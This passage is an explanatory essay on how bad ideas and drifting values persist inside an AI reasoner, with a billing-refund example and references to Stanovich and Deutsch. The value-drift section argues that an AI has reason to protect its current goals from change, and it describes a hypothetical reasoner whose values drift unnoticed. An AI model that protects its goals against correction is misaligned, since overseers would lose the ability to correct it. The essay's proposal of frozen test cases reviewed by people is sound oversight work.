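Checking works much better if the reasoner removes every copy of an idea after finding a fault in one. Suppose each of 100 copies has a 0.05 per cent chance of being caught in each round of checking. The chance of catching at least one is then about 5 per cent per round, and the reasoner will probably eliminate the idea within 14 rounds. The more copies there are, the more likely the reasoner is to catch one. But it has to recognise all the others, including any that have become part of a script or a trained habit, and the idea may still come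 back if the reasoner tends to think of it again.

The model also leaves out ideas that change *p*. Each round, a variant that is never caught gains on an otherwise identical variant that is caught at the normal rate by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). Its lead grows by about 1 per cent a round if *p* is 1 per cent, and doubles every round if *p* is 50 per cent. Stricter checks remove more bad ideas, but they also give a bigger advantage to any they can't detect. This matters only if such variants turn up, and strict checks leave fewer bad ideas for them to develop from.

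An idea can also protect other ideas. Suppose the reasoner adopts the rule "don't reopen settled questions", which saves time but lowers the catch rate for all ideas from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Bad ideas with a 0.5 per cent advantage had been becoming less common, but now they spread. The rule may be sensible most of the time, and the ideas it protects may be unrelated to it. Deutsch describes something similar in societies whose anti-rational memes together suppress nearly all new ideas.

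### When a value changes

A good enough experiment will reveal a false belief, such as the belief that glitches cause the failures. No experiment can show in the same way that the reasoner has come to want the wrong thing, because all its predictions may still come true.

An AI has a reason to protect its current goals, since it would do less to achieve them if its goals changed. A more capable AI should be better at protecting them, but only if it notices a change in time. Once its goals have changed, it has the same reason to protect the new ones.

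Suppose a company tells the billing reasoner to treat customers fairly. It gives refunds to customers who complain about being overcharged, then notices that others overcharged by the same error got nothing, and starts refunding them too. Over the next year it looks up past decisions so often that it comes to read "fairly" as "consistently", and it refuses a refund to a customer whose situation is different. The first change looks like learning and the second like corruption, but the reasoner could give a reason for both.

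Stanovich accepts that there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge memes. He thinks people have to revise their goals gradually until they fit together better, partly by asking which of their desires they want to have. Blackmore agrees that there is no neutral standpoint, but asks why the revision should favour the individual's interests. Someone who put the whole ecosystem first, or great works of science and literature, might reason just as well. In another review, *The Robot's Rebellion*, Clark adds that the desire for independence may itself come from our genes and culture, and that on Stanovich's view the process might never reach a stable end.

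Making goals fit together also doesn't guarantee that they improve. Reading "fairly" as "consistently" would make the billing reasoner's decisions fit together very well.

It can even be hard to tell what somebody valued before the change. In the comments on *Stanovich, ‘The Robot’s Rebellion’ (mini-review)*, one person argued that people value ice cream only because they have learned to associate it with things they really value, such as fat and sugar. Another suggested taking away someone's ice cream and offering them lard and sugar instead. If ice cream is only a means, somebody who switches to a better source of fat and sugar has learned a better way to get what they value, but if they valued ice cream for itself, they have lost something they cared about.

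One way to judge a change is to ask whether the reasoner's earlier self would have accepted it. An investigator could restore a copy saved before the change, show it the relevant facts and arguments without the later notes, and see whether it agrees. The copy might accept that everyone who was overcharged deserves a refund, but not that fairness just means consistency. However, an earlier self can be wrong. Goetz points out that Americans once kept slaves while believing that all people were equal. Many of them would have refused to take that belief to its logical conclusion and give up slavery, a change we now regard as moral progress.

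The investigator could also ask whether the new value would have spread even if it were no better than the old one. The consistent reading spread because past decisions were easy to look up, which has nothing to do with whether it is fairer. Its popularity is therefore no evidence in its favour, though it may still be right.

An AI that works for other people can ask them what they meant, an advantage that a person examining their own values doesn't have. The company could write down its answers to 50 difficult refund cases at the start and store them where the reasoner can't change them. Each month, a copy of the reasoner with its current notes but no access to the answers would decide the same cases. If its decisions changed, someone at the company would read the reasons and decide whether to accept the change. This works best while the people who gave the instruction are still there and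 can follow the reasoning. Over decades, other people will replace them and may have a different idea of fairness, perhaps partly because of the AI's own decisions.
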